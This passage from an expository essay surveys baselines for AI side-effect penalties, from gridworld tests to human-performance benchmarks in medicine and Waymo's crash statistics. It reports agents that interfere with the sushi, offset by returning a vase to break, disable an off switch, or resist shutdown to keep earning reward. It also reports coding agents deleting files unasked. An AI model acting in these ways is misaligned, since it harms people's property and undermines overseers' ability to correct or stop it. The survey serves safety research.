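- *Attainable utility*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, uses a set of other goals that the agent might have had. It is the average change, up or down, in how well the agent could achieve them.

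An obvious defect of unreachability is that it doesn't penalize further damage once the baseline is out of reach. An agent that breaks one vase can't get back to a baseline with no broken vases, so it receives the maximum penalty of 1, and the penalty stays the same if it breaks another ninety-nine. The other two measures increase with the damage.

Let *s*ₜ be the actual state after *t* steps, and let *N*(*s*) be the state that follows *s* if the agent does nothing for one step. *N*ᵗ(*s*) is the state reached from *s* if the agent does nothing for *t* steps.

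| Baseline | State after *t* steps | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | *s*₀ | How things were when the agent began |
| Inaction | *N*ᵗ(*s*₀) | How things would be if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | *N*(*s*ₜ₋₁) | How things would be if the agent had skipped only its last action |

### The starting state and the sushi

The starting state works well as a baseline if nothing except the agent ever changes. In Krakovna and colleagues' counterexample, the agent has to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi towards a customer, who will eat it if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent can reach its goal by two equally short routes, but on one of them it passes through the sushi's square and knocks the dish off the belt.

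The starting-state baseline is a world that still contains the sushi. If the customer eats it, the agent can never return to a state with sushi, so the relative reachability measure penalizes the agent. If the agent knocks the dish off the belt, the sushi survives and the penalty is smaller. The agent therefore deprives the customer of a meal, although its task has nothing to do with sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. It happens because the baseline penalizes the agent for irreversible changes that other people or natural processes cause.

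### Never having acted, and the vase

The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere. The customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so a world without the sushi matches the baseline.

Researchers define inaction in several ways. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein define it as the agent never having been switched on. Krakovna and colleagues define it as the agent being present but choosing a "do nothing" action at every step. The difference can matter because an agent's mere presence can affect its environment, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021).

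Both versions create a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off.

1. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the baseline soon contains a broken vase.
2. The agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its 50 points.
3. The vase is now intact, which differs from the baseline, so the agent pays a penalty at every step.
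4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, the world matches the baseline again, and the penalties stop.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase stays intact. An agent that leaves the vase safe for 15 steps ends up with 35 points, while one that lets it break after 3 steps ends up with 47. Krakovna and colleagues call this second behavior *offsetting*. The designers presumably wanted the vase off the belt so that it wouldn't break, but they rewarded only the removal, so the agent treats the intact vase as a side effect to undo.

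The starting-state baseline gives the right result for the vase, because the vase was intact at the start, and the inaction baseline gives the right result for the sushi. But the two situations are physically very similar, since in both a belt is carrying an object towards its destruction. They differ in what people want to happen to the object, and neither baseline contains that information.

### Skipping only the last action

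Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which resets at every step. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. At the next step, the baseline is a world where the vase is already safe and the agent does nothing, so leaving the vase alone adds no penalty. Putting it back doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would still eat it if the agent skipped its last action.

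But the simple version of this baseline fails to penalize delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase *on* the belt and it breaks two steps later. Just after the agent's action, the vase is still intact, so there is hardly any deviation. By the time it breaks, the vase is already on the belt and would break whether or not the agent skipped its latest action, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage.

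The solution is to run two simulations of the future, called inaction rollouts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent can be penalized for the difference when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after that. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving the state *k* steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9 and the vase breaks after two steps, the penalty is 0.9² = 81% of what it would be for breaking the vase at once.

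### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, tiny environments made of squares. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because current agents work in far more complicated surroundings, but they show the failures clearly. Besides the sushi and the vase, the experiments included a box that blocked the way to a goal. The agent could push the box down into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right.

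The researchers trained a separate agent for each combination of baseline and deviation measure. Each agent had 10,000 attempts, the last 1,000 without random exploration. For each combination, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. With discounted relative reachability as the measure, the agents learned to do the following.

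| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the sushi off the belt | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the sushi alone |
| Vase | Keeps the vase safe | Puts the vase back to break | Keeps the vase safe |
| Box | Pushes the box to the right | Pushes the box to the right | Pushes the box to the right |

Attainable utility gave much the same results. Unreachability scored 0 in the box world with every baseline, because either push is irreversible and so incurs the maximum penalty. It avoided interference in the sushi world only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did. The agent therefore received the maximum penalty all the time, and saving the sushi would not have reduced it.

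Offsetting also depended on the deviation measure. With the inaction baseline and *undiscounted* relative reachability, the agent left the vase safely off the belt, because taking it off was reversible and so carried no penalty. When the same measure counted gains in reachability as well as losses, the agent offset again.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the experiments in those worlds mainly tested whether a penalty would introduce bad behaviour. Only the box world tested whether a penalty could prevent damage the agent would otherwise cause. The researchers chose β using a performance score that represented the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. Designers of a real agent have no such score for side effects they haven't thought of. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which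 nobody has outside a small simulation.

In a further experiment, the agent could disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if the measure penalised only losses of reachability or attainable utility, but left it alone if the measure penalised gains too. But penalising gains also discourages an agent from improving anything.

### The winding road

The stepwise baseline passed all three main tests, but Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where it fails. An agent driving a car along a winding road spills a passenger's coffee. The penalty depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that moment. The car would have left the road and crashed, spilling the coffee anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill. Simulating the future doesn't help, because the agent does nothing in both simulations and the car crashes in both.

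Lindner and colleagues generalise the objection to any task that needs continuous control. If the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, even the original inaction baseline leads to a crash, because the agent does nothing from the start. They also object to simulations in which the agent can't act again. An agent considering a jump can't plan its landing in such a simulation, so it may be penalised for a fall it would easily have avoided. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next.

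Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, but see no general way to define such a baseline. Lindner and colleagues consider asking experts to write a safe policy for each task, which takes time and isn't always possible. Relying on experts would also lose part of the appeal of side-effect penalties, since designers would again have to describe good behaviour case by case.

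### When undoing an effect is right

An agent should sometimes offset its own effects. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from later work by Krakovna, an agent on its way to the shops opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should close the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. If the measure counts changes in both directions, the agent receives another penalty for closing the door, because that changes the vase's future a second time.

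The inaction baseline makes the agent close the door, but for the same reason it also makes the agent put the other vase back on the belt. Krakovna's later work proposes keeping that baseline and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore harmful side effects of completing the task. Some tasks are never complete, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

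They suggest separating the steps towards a goal from the consequences of reaching it. Opening the door is a step towards shopping, so the agent should undo its effects. The vase's survival is a consequence of taking it off the belt, so the agent should not undo it. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it requires a causal model of the environment and a goal that the agent clearly reaches at some point.

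In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) propose a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. It would then have a reason to close the door during the same trip, but no reason to reverse something it did long ago. That seems sensible, because people may have come to rely on an old change. However, harm that appears after the period ends would still go unpenalised, and in a moving car even a short period of doing nothing is long enough for a crash.

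### Weather, waste and the weight of the penalty

Lindner and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all the inaction baselines. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement can eventually change the weather, so acting leads to a very different world from inaction. If β is large, the agent does nothing, and if β is small enough to let it act, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead. An agent whose movements cause one storm and prevent another would then receive no penalty if storms were equally likely whether or not it acted.

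A better baseline can't help if the deviation measure leaves out what matters. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste, with an idle plant as the baseline. The agent will prefer a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases a lot of oxygen.

Choosing β is also difficult. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may move the agent straight from doing nothing to acting unsafely. Naiff and Goel add that the designers may not notice this, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

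### Recent uses

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal and penalized for any loss of attainable utility compared with doing nothing.

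In one version, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the shortest route. An agent with no side-effect penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because it smashed the vat to get past. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Doing nothing would also have left the person trapped, so the agent was penalized for breaking the vat but not for leaving the person inside. The worse-than-nothing account likewise treats neglect as harmless. The penalty gave the agent no reason to help, and when the researchers added a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

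For language models, it isn't obvious what doing nothing would be. Naiff and Goel treat ChatGPT's statement that it isn't designed for a certain kind of conversation as its "do nothing" action. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a version of the attainable-utility penalty for language-model assistants and ranks it above usefulness but below obedience and honesty. Nayebi defines "no action" as an imaginary move that leaves the world exactly as it is, which avoids having to predict what would happen without the agent. But if the world also changes by itself, the baseline is the state just before the action, and the incentive to interfere could return. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty to language-model agents, using a designated cautious action as the baseline, and acknowledge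 that specifying one is not always easy.

Tests of coding agents also use baselines. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checks for unrequested changes by comparing a project's files after the agent's work with a copy of the original. In its file-management tasks, agents using GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, deleted files without being asked in 24% of cases with one agent framework and 16.5% with another. The starting state is a reasonable baseline here because the agent works alone on the project. In a shared project, the same comparison would wrongly attribute colleagues' edits to the agent.

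*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), another test of coding agents, uses the scope of the user's instruction instead of a baseline state. An outcome counts as unintended if the user didn't ask for it, a careful agent could have done the job without it, and it violates normal expectations. Deleting temporary files that the agent generated may be part of the job, but deleting the same number of unrelated files from the same folder is not. Unlike a gridworld agent, a language model has an instruction to interpret in this way.

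Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to the idea of an agent that nobody deployed, but they compare how *good* the two futures are instead of how different they are. Let *V* be the expected value of the future with the agent, *V*₀ its value without the agent, and *V*₁ the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a random arrangement of the world. The agent does damage if *V* is below *V*₀, and its performance is catastrophic to degree η if

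*V* ≤ *V*₀ − η(*V*₀ − *V*₁).

In the gridworld example, *V*₀ is about 7.8 and *V*₁ is 0. An agent that reduces the value to 3.9 is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.5, while one that knocks over a vase and reduces it to 7.7 is catastrophic to a degree close to 0. An agent that saves a vase from the belt raises the value, so this comparison gives it no reason to put the vase back. But calculating *V* requires knowing what people value, and side-effect penalties were meant to work without that knowledge.

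## How the AI baselines match the philosophical ones

Most of the baselines used in side-effect penalties have a counterpart in the philosophical debate, although designers choose them to prevent bad incentives such as interference and offsetting, not to define harm. Writers on AI draw some of these connections, and the rest come from comparing the definitions.

| AI baseline | Closest philosophical baseline | Source of the link |
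|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Status quo, as things stood at one time | Comparing the definitions |
| Never having acted | Counterfactual, applied to the agent's whole career | Partly Krakovna and colleagues, who call this state a counterfactual |
| Skipping the last action | Inaction, as in the worse-than-nothing account | Comparing the definitions |
| A trusted or human policy | Normality | Partly *Counterfactual Harm*, which suggests standard clinical practice as a default |
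| No direct counterpart | Entitlement | Comparing the definitions |

The two definitions of "never having acted" match different philosophical baselines. In the first, nobody switched the agent on, so a person or another program might have done its work. This is the counterfactual baseline, with the agent's deployment as the event. In the second, the agent is switched on but idle, and nobody does the work. This is closer to the worse-than-nothing account, applied to the agent's whole time in operation.

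Immerman's version of the worse-than-nothing account and the stepwise baseline both cover only the time an act takes. But Immerman imagines the agent doing nothing to one person, while the stepwise baseline removes the last action's effects on everybody. Both give odd results on the winding road. If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, the car would crash, so the worse-than-nothing account implies that a driver who spills a passenger's coffee has benefited the passenger.

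### What a trusted person would do

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), says a baseline should describe what happens by default, not what should happen. In the comments, Alexander Turner suggests replacing "do nothing" with a simple trained policy that captures "what should happen normally". That phrase combines the predictive and moral senses of "normal", as Nozick's did.

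According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents in testing rather than in training. But developers already use a kind of normality baseline in training. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* describes the leading language models of its time as trained for reward, with a penalty for departing from a "base policy" that only makes predictions. If the base policy gives an action probability *p*, the penalty for always taking that action is −ln *p* times a weight. When *p* is one in a thousand, the penalty is about 6.9 times the weight.

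Suppose the base policy is a prediction of what a trusted person would do. If the person would never take a certain action, the penalty for it should be unlimited. But a predictor trained on little data about the person will still give the action some probability, so the penalty is finite and a large enough reward can outweigh it. The paper argues that such a penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent. The baseline also has the usual weakness of normality, because if the examples contain a lot of careless work, the penalty for careless work is small.

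### Lost options and lost well-being

An account of harm compares how well off a person is in two situations, whereas most side-effect penalties compare states of the world or what the agent could go on to do. Overman and Bayati explain that attainable utility relies on the idea that an action that greatly affects many other goals probably greatly affects the true goal too. This is plausible for a vase next to the agent. But Turner points out that breaking vases on the other side of the planet would make no difference to what the agent can achieve, although their owner loses just as much.

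Physical change is an even worse substitute for well-being. Naiff and Goel describe an agent whose actions slightly disturb the Earth's motion, which will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. A penalty on change gives the agent a reason not to remove it, though the removal would be a benefit on nearly any account of harm.

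Designers can instead penalize harm to individuals. Li and colleagues imagine four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Giving everyone surgery at both stages produces the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Replacing the second operation with medication lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. A penalty on change wouldn't reliably lead to this option, because a cure can change a patient as much as a complication.

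*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty for harm on language-model agents that do favours for each other, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. The penalty reduced the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%.

### Duties that an idle agent neglects

If the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, an agent that neglects a duty isn't penalized. Krakovna says that if nobody had deployed an agent and someone died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. This seems right for a robot vacuum cleaner in a house where someone has a heart attack, but not for an agent that a hospital relies on to watch patients' heart monitors. Under the counterfactual baseline, in which the agent was never switched on, the neglect is penalized if nurses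 would have watched the monitors instead, but not if the hospital had no nurses to spare.

The entitlement baseline covers both hospitals, because each owes its patients care. Richens and colleagues let a designer enter such a duty by hand. In their example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients, a bystander who gives no treatment does no harm, because the bystander's default is to do nothing. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, that treatment is the default. Their model implies that 30% of patients would die untreated but survive with treatment 1, so a doctor who gives no treatment does an expected harm of 0.3. Since the bystander and the doctor act the same way, the difference in harm comes entirely from the duty the designer entered beforehand.

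*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, comes closer to an entitlement baseline. It compares an action with doing nothing, or with a "no-op" that a contract identifies. The contract also determines which changes matter: an action has side effects if it changes something the contract lists, such as a ledger or database, and the agent can't freely and quickly reverse the change. But if the baseline is doing nothing, an agent that fails to make a payment its owner owes has changed nothing. The parties could name the payment as the no-op, but they would first have to agree that the agent has a duty to make it.

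### Undoing a rescue and undoing an accident

Suppose one agent pulls a drowning child out of a pool, and another accidentally knocks a child in. The second agent should undo what it did, and the rescuer should not. The inaction baseline gives both agents a reason to undo their effects, while the stepwise baseline gives neither of them a reason to.

In Immerman's case, Batman gives Robin golf clubs and then takes them back. Robin also returns to his original position, but taking the clubs back harmed him because by then they were his. If Batman had only lent him the clubs, he could have taken them back without wronging him. The clubs move the same way in both cases, so we can't judge from their movements whether returning to the earlier state is right without knowing what Batman owed Robin.

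For tasks with occasional rewards, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. Once the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the safe vase becomes part of the baseline. Opening the front door on the way to the shops earns no reward, so the agent still has a reason to close it. The rewards thus serve as a rough record of which changes people are entitled to keep. This method fails for good deeds that the designers didn't think to reward. An agent that rescued the child on its way to another task would still have a reason to put the child back.

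A different problem with the stepwise baseline is that it includes damage the agent has already set in motion. In another of Krakovna's examples, an agent accelerates along a road where a pedestrian will be crossing at a red light. If the baseline uses simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates. After that, driving on adds no penalty, because the agent would also hit the pedestrian if it did nothing.

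A status quo baseline includes the results of past injustice in much the same way, so it counts the return of a stolen house as a loss to the thief's family. The stepwise penalty does at least penalize the agent once, when it acts. But this only lowers the agent's reward. Unlike damages, it doesn't pay for repairs, and it gives the agent no reason to repair the harm.

### Degrees of catastrophe

In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues published a definition of catastrophic performance that measures an agent against a future without it. They reject the best possible result as a baseline because an agent can fall short of it and still do a lot of good. They also reject the worst possible result as the other end of the scale, because it represents a malicious agent and they are concerned with agents that cause disasters while pursuing something else. For example, people who clear a rainforest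 harm the animals in it, but far less than if they had set out to torture them.

The *baseline value* is what the future would be worth to the designer without the agent. The agent does damage if it makes the future worth less than that, but not if it merely achieves less than it could have. This is the distinction between harming and failing to benefit, drawn with a counterfactual baseline.

Even without the agent, the future would suit human preferences quite well, because people have improved the world and will keep improving it, and because evolution has fitted their needs to what their surroundings provide, such as oxygen. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a future with no such connection to what people want. Formally, such a future is a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the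 shortest program can describe.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. Suppose a designer wants to build a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A program can fill the cells at random using a formula only 12 symbols long, but the result will almost certainly contain no city. They argue informally that no formula this short could describe either a city worth having or the designer's worst nightmare, a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline value but far above the worst case.

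The degree of catastrophe runs from 0 at the baseline value to 1 at the orthogonal value. In the gridworld example, these values are 7.8 and 0. Of the baseline value, 4.1 comes from the world's starting state and 3.7 from improvements people would later make. An agent that froze the world in its starting state would achieve 4.1, so the degree of catastrophe would be 3.7 ÷ 7.8, or about 0.47. But a penalty measured from the starting state would be zero, because nothing would have changed.

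Comparing an agent's performance with a baseline value seems a better measure of disaster than any penalty on change, but it has the usual problem with preemption. If a rival company would otherwise have released an equally destructive agent, the baseline value is already low, so the agent that ruins the world counts as doing almost no damage. The measure also counts only what the designer values. If the landowner upstream deploys an agent that diverts all the farmer's water to the landowner's fields, its performance may be well above the baseline despite the harm to the farmer.

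### Leaving it to the human

Marklund and colleagues describe a baseline proposed by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy as closely related to theirs. It is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. As *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains, the human and the AI share one set of actions, as if they were using the same keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the human act. Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle" requires that the AI not make things worse, by the user's own lights, than leaving them to the user. In Kosoy's original formula, since revised, the average over possible worlds of

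max(0, value if the user acts − value if the AI acts)

must stay below a small limit, whenever we stop to measure it.

In Kosoy's formula, as in Richens and colleagues' definition of harm, a gain in one world can't cancel a loss in another. Marklund and colleagues average across worlds before comparing, so gains and losses do cancel. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and each is worth 10 without the AI's help. With it, one is worth 20 and the other 0. The average is still 10, so the AI does no damage by Marklund and colleagues' definition. By Kosoy's formula, the shortfalls are 0 and 10, so the average shortfall is 5.

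Delegation also gives a sensible comparison on the winding road, because it compares the agent's steering with a human's rather than with no one steering. But this requires a competent human. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a limit on how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance, assuming that the human never makes an irreversible mistake and at least sometimes takes the best action. For work that no human can do, the baseline is too low to offer much protection.

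An AI can satisfy the principle by always delegating. To do better, it could sample five actions from its model of the user's behaviour and choose the most promising. The AI then has at most about a 5% chance of choosing an action that the user would take 1% of the time, which limits how far it can stray from what the user might have done.

The Hippocratic principle protects only the user. If the user would have robbed a neighbour, an AI that carries out the robbery more skilfully makes nothing worse from the user's point of view. If we instead measure the neighbour's well-being against delegation, an AI that steals half of what the user would have stolen counts as benefiting the neighbour, just as Knight counted as benefiting Phil by choking him.

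## Human performance as the yardstick for harm by AI

Kosoy's Hippocratic principle compares an AI with the person who would otherwise do the work. Hospitals, car companies and regulators often judge AI in a similar way. The comparison is simplest for decision support, where a program advises the person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor reading a scan. On the counterfactual baseline, the program harms a patient if the doctor would have got the case right alone but gets it wrong with its advice.

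Suppose a doctor would diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly alone, and diagnoses 88 correctly with AI.

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong alone | 12 | 8 |

The AI rescues 12 cases and spoils 4. If a wrong diagnosis always leaves the patient worse off, the AI harms 4% of the patients even though accuracy rises by 8 points. As with Richens and colleagues' two treatments, the harm can't be calculated from the averages alone, because accuracy would also rise from 80% to 88% if the AI rescued 8 cases and spoiled none, or rescued 20 and spoiled 12.

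### Shortlists that leave out the right answer

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that give a person a shortlist of possible answers, called a prediction set, and require the person to choose from it. This can raise accuracy because people don't have to judge when to trust the system. But if the shortlist leaves out the right answer, someone who would have found it alone will get the case wrong. The researchers look for ways to limit how often this happens.

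Straitouri and colleagues count a harm whenever a person gets a case wrong with the system that they would have got right alone. Like Richens and colleagues, they don't offset these harms with cases where the system prevents a mistake. But Richens and colleagues would start with people who use the system and ask how they would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues do the reverse, using people's performance alone to work out how they would have done with the system, so designers can estimate the harm before anyone relies on it.

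The estimate still needs an assumption, the simplest being that a person who would choose correctly from a shortlist would still do so if some wrong answers were removed. Under this assumption, the system harms only people who would be right alone and whose shortlist omits the right answer. Nobody can test this assumption, because the same person can't see the same case for the first time twice.

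A weaker assumption is that removing wrong answers from the shortlist doesn't lower people's *average* success. Experiments can test this assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm. Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly, and the shortlist omits the right answer for 4 of those 80 but includes it for 15 of the other 20. The harm is at least 4%. It could be as high as 19%, because the doctor may still misdiagnose up to 15 patients whose shortlists include the right answer, and all 15 could be patients the doctor would have diagnosed correctly alone. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range is often wide in practice.

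Straitouri and colleagues tested their method on two sets of human data. In one, 145 people working alone gave 32,431 labels to blurred or distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object. In the other, 2,751 people gave 194,407 labels using shortlists of different lengths. A shortlist of all 16 labels does no harm, since the person is in effect working alone. Every setting that shortened the list caused some harm, according to estimates that rely on the untestable assumption. In the first set, the most accurate settings harmed more than 1% of cases, so a designer who wanted to keep harm below 1% had to accept lower accuracy. The researchers count all mistakes as equally harmful. The trade-off is probably real, but its size could be very different in medicine, where some mistakes are more serious than others.

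In a newer design, the person proposes some answers and the AI then edits the list. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that the AI produces the best list by using two thresholds, one for keeping an answer the person proposed and another for adding an answer the person missed. Designers can therefore limit how often the AI discards a correct human answer without making it add every answer the person left out.

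Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend this to conversations, where it's harder to say what the person would have thought alone. By the third exchange, the AI has already influenced the person's answers. The paper lets users choose the rule the AI must follow. For example, one rule might require the AI to keep the right answer on its list if the person's latest list includes it, and another might require this if the person has ever proposed it. If the AI has talked someone out of the right answer, only the second rule still requires the AI to include it.

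In one experiment, 50 people each estimated the number of shapes in 20 crowded pictures. They saw each picture for one second and gave a range of three numbers. An AI that had seen a noisier version then showed them its own list, and they saw the picture again for half a second before revising their range. With one version of the system, people whose range had included the right number dropped it 35.3% of the time when the AI's list omitted it and 5.1% of the time when the list included it.

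Difficult pictures that misled both the people and the AI could explain part of this gap. But the researchers randomly assigned people to different versions, and people abandoned right answers more often with a version that allowed more omissions. This is better evidence that the omissions themselves changed people's minds. Noorani and colleagues count an omission as harm even if the person ignores it, as nearly two-thirds did, so their measure is closer to the risk of harm than to harm itself.

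### Who notices a spoiled case

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, divide cases more finely, with what they call a counterfactual outcomes matrix. It separates patients who have a disease from those who don't, because missing a cancer is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Their illustrative figures for a cancer screening clinic work out as follows for 1,000 patients.

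| | Right either way | Right only with AI | Wrong only with AI | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with cancer | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 800 without cancer | 550 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

With AI, the clinic finds 15 more cancers and raises 20 fewer false alarms. Lehner and Yeo give each outcome a value, such as 2 for finding a cancer and −10 for missing one. The average value per patient rises from 0.18 without AI to 0.40 with it.

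They then add the effects of praise and blame on the clinic. A missed cancer often leads to a review, while hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis. They suppose that reviewers identify 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI, but only 1% of those found because of it. The clinic loses 30 for each miss identified and gains 5 for each success identified. With similar figures for false alarms, the clinic's average falls by about 0.25, to 0.15, which is lower than it was without AI. A clinic that follows its own interests would therefore reject a system that helps its patients. The numbers are invented, and smaller penalties would reverse the result, but it is plausible that people pay more attention to the cases AI spoils than to those it rescues.

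Reviewers may also overestimate how many errors the AI caused. Once they know where a tumour is, it looks obvious, so they may wrongly conclude that the doctor would have seen it without the AI. Lehner and Yeo describe a malpractice suit, not involving AI, in which the plaintiff won more than $800,000 even though the radiologist's witnesses argued that nobody could have found the cancer without knowing its location.

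One remedy is for doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, both patients and clinics did well when doctors decided first and consulted the AI only if they were unsure. The recorded diagnosis is also direct evidence of what the doctor would have decided alone, although a doctor who expects help may look less carefully. Deciding first takes extra time.

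Improving an AI makes its mistakes rarer, but it could also make each mistake more harmful. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, assume that doctors trust a more accurate model more. Doctors are then less likely to overrule its advice, which makes correct advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful. This is an assumption of their statistical method rather than a finding, but they explain how trial data could refute it.

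### The missed tumour

Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses AI to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it overlooks a tumour that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The hospital and the patient's family agree that a doctor would probably have found the tumour. The family says the system harmed the patient. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so we should compare the patient's death only with what could have happened under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default.

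The hospital's reply gives good reason for its decision but does little to show that the hospital did no harm. The hospital has good reason to prefer 88 correct diagnoses out of 100 to 80, but this patient is one of the 4 whose cases the AI spoiled. Similarly, Immerman's parent was right to throw a rock at the attacking dog, but the rock still harmed the dog.

The hospital also has to show that its policy was the best one available. It could have had both a doctor and the AI read every scan. If that would have caught the tumour at a reasonable cost, the hospital's policy was not the best, and the family's complaint that it should have used both is stronger than a complaint that it should have used a doctor alone.

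The family's baseline is also uncertain, because doctors would only probably have found the tumour. If doctors find 70% of tumours like this one, there is a 30% chance that the patient would have died anyway. The AI's overall accuracy doesn't help settle whether doctors would have found this tumour, because the AI and the doctors may miss different ones.

### How Waymo builds its average driver

For self-driving cars, the comparison is usually with a large population of drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, updated its figures in September 2026. *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that the company calculates its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The 841 in that title is an estimate of the number of crashes prevented, which Waymo converts into people by assuming at least one injury per crash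 (Waymo, 2026). These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and that Waymo's cars had about 185.

The 1,026 crashes never happened, so Waymo has to estimate them. The method that Waymo described in March 2026 has four steps:

1. Take the crashes that people reported to the police, and the miles they drove, in the places where Waymo operates. Keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that its taxis use, which at that time excluded freeways.
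2. Add an allowance for unreported crashes. The federal road safety regulator estimates that people don't report 32% of crashes with injuries.
3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.
4. Multiply the resulting crash rate by the number of miles Waymo's cars have driven.

Waymo compares human benchmarks with the crashes it must report to the regulator, including those where another driver was at fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article covering the first 56.7 million miles, also matches vehicle types, road types and locations.

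Up to the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.90, which includes an allowance for unreported crashes. Without that allowance, the benchmark falls to about 2.65 and Waymo's advantage to about 73%. Location matters even more. The benchmark is 7.47 in San Francisco but only 1.98 in Phoenix, so a comparison with the wrong city could make the same car look safe or dangerous.

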